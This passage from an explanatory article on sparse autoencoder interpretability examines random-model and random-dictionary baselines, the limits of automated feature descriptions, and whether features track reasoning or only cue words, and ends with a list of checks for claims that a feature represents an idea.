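The theorem assumes that different pieces of reasoning share nothing except the cue, so it does not show that sparsity favours words over ideas. If they also shared a direction for, say, doubt, that direction would be just as stable as the cue, and the autoencoder could keep it just as easily. The experiments are meant to find out whether a model has such a direction. The theorem also leaves out training, in which an autoencoder learns its own directions. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their tests.

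### Random models

A test is of little use if features would pass it even when there was nothing to find. Researchers can check for this in probes by using control tasks. To check a dictionary, they can randomise the language model or the dictionary itself and see whether the features still pass.

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, in one version keeping the original embeddings, and trained a dictionary on each layer they studied. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each dictionary, and then to judge from each description whether the marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores on this task for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, the random versions scored lower, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference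 between the trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

A random model has not learned any ideas, but its activations still reflect which token it has read. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may simply preserve structure that is already in the input. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

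Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse z is the same. A dictionary could therefore find easily described single-token features in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found that random layers can make their input sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They do not claim that dictionaries for trained models contain only such features.

### Random dictionaries

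Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

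| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the concept test, a classifier uses the single most informative feature to detect a property such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, changing features should switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

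Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained dictionaries. But they compare the trained dictionary with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

The most successful baseline also isn't very random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The baseline's encoder can also learn freely. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the scores fell only to 0.64 for concepts and 0.68 for editing. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

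They also tested whether good reconstruction is better evidence, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. If the same is true of real models, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rarer ideas.

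### What a good description score shows

Automated interpretation gave similar results. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most. A second copy used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and nearly as high when the directions stayed close to their random starting values. The dictionary with a random encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

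A high score shows that the description distinguishes texts that activate the feature from random texts, but not whether the feature responds to an idea or only to its usual words. Suppose the 50 texts that activate a feature all express doubt and contain "wait", and the 50 random texts do neither. The descriptions "doubt" and "the word 'wait'" would then both score 100%. Only texts that express doubt without using "wait", or use "wait" without expressing doubt, could show which description is more accurate, and a random sample may contain none.

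The wording of a feature's description is also a poor guide to whether the feature tracks an idea or only its usual words. GPT-4o mini described one feature of a partly random dictionary as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Korznikov and colleagues count such features as abstract, but this one might equally be responding to a list of adjectives.

### How far the negative result reaches

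Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. A word such as "therefore" is evidence that a text contains reasoning, so a feature that combined many kinds of evidence might respond to the word alone and fail the second requirement. They accept that their results do not rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning.

Reasoning may also be spread over many features or many tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that token-level features predicted most properties of a whole reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistics did, even after a transformer had combined the features from all the step's tokens. An autoencoder trained on whole steps did better. It predicted a step's length and first word almost perfectly, but these are properties of the step's form rather than its reasoning.

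Ma and colleagues may also have missed a feature for reasoning because they tested only the 100 features with the strongest contrast, out of 16,384 in each Gemma dictionary. Selecting by contrast favours whatever differs most consistently between the two groups, which may well be a stock phrase. In the Gemma 3 models, the two collections of reasoning texts shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features, as one would expect if many of the features reflected the style of a collection.

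*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes the same problem in a comparison of good and bad reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from −1 to 1, the features chosen for their contrast scored 0.79 for separating the two groups, while all the features together scored 0.005. The paper attributes the jump to the selection itself, because the features were chosen for differing between the groups. Much of the difference between the groups was also just whether the solution was complete.

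These replies limit the conclusion to features chosen by contrast, but they don't provide evidence that any of those features represents reasoning.

### A sequence of checks

The errors described above suggest a series of checks for anyone who claims that a feature tracks an idea:

1. Choose the feature using texts that differ in the idea but are alike in subject, style and length, then confirm the difference on new texts. This catches features for a genre or a finished solution, as well as differences that exist only because of the selection.
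2. Insert the feature's usual words into unrelated text, and compare the effect with that of random words. This catches features for particular tokens.
3. Write texts that keep the typical phrasing but lack the idea. This catches features for longer phrases and sentence patterns, which inserting a few words can miss.
4. Reword or translate the original texts, and have someone who cannot see the activations check that the idea is still there. This catches features that respond to only one way of expressing it, and the check on meaning prevents a bad paraphrase from counting against a good feature.
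5. Repeat these tests on features from a random model and a partly random dictionary, and on a feature whose meaning is already well established. The random features reveal tests that are too easy to pass, and the established one reveals tests that are too hard.
6. Remove the feature where it is normally active, and see whether the behaviour changes. This catches features that the model does not use.
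7. Strengthen the feature while preventing the model from writing its usual word. If a feature for doubt no longer leads to any backtracking once "Wait" is blocked, it probably only promotes the word.
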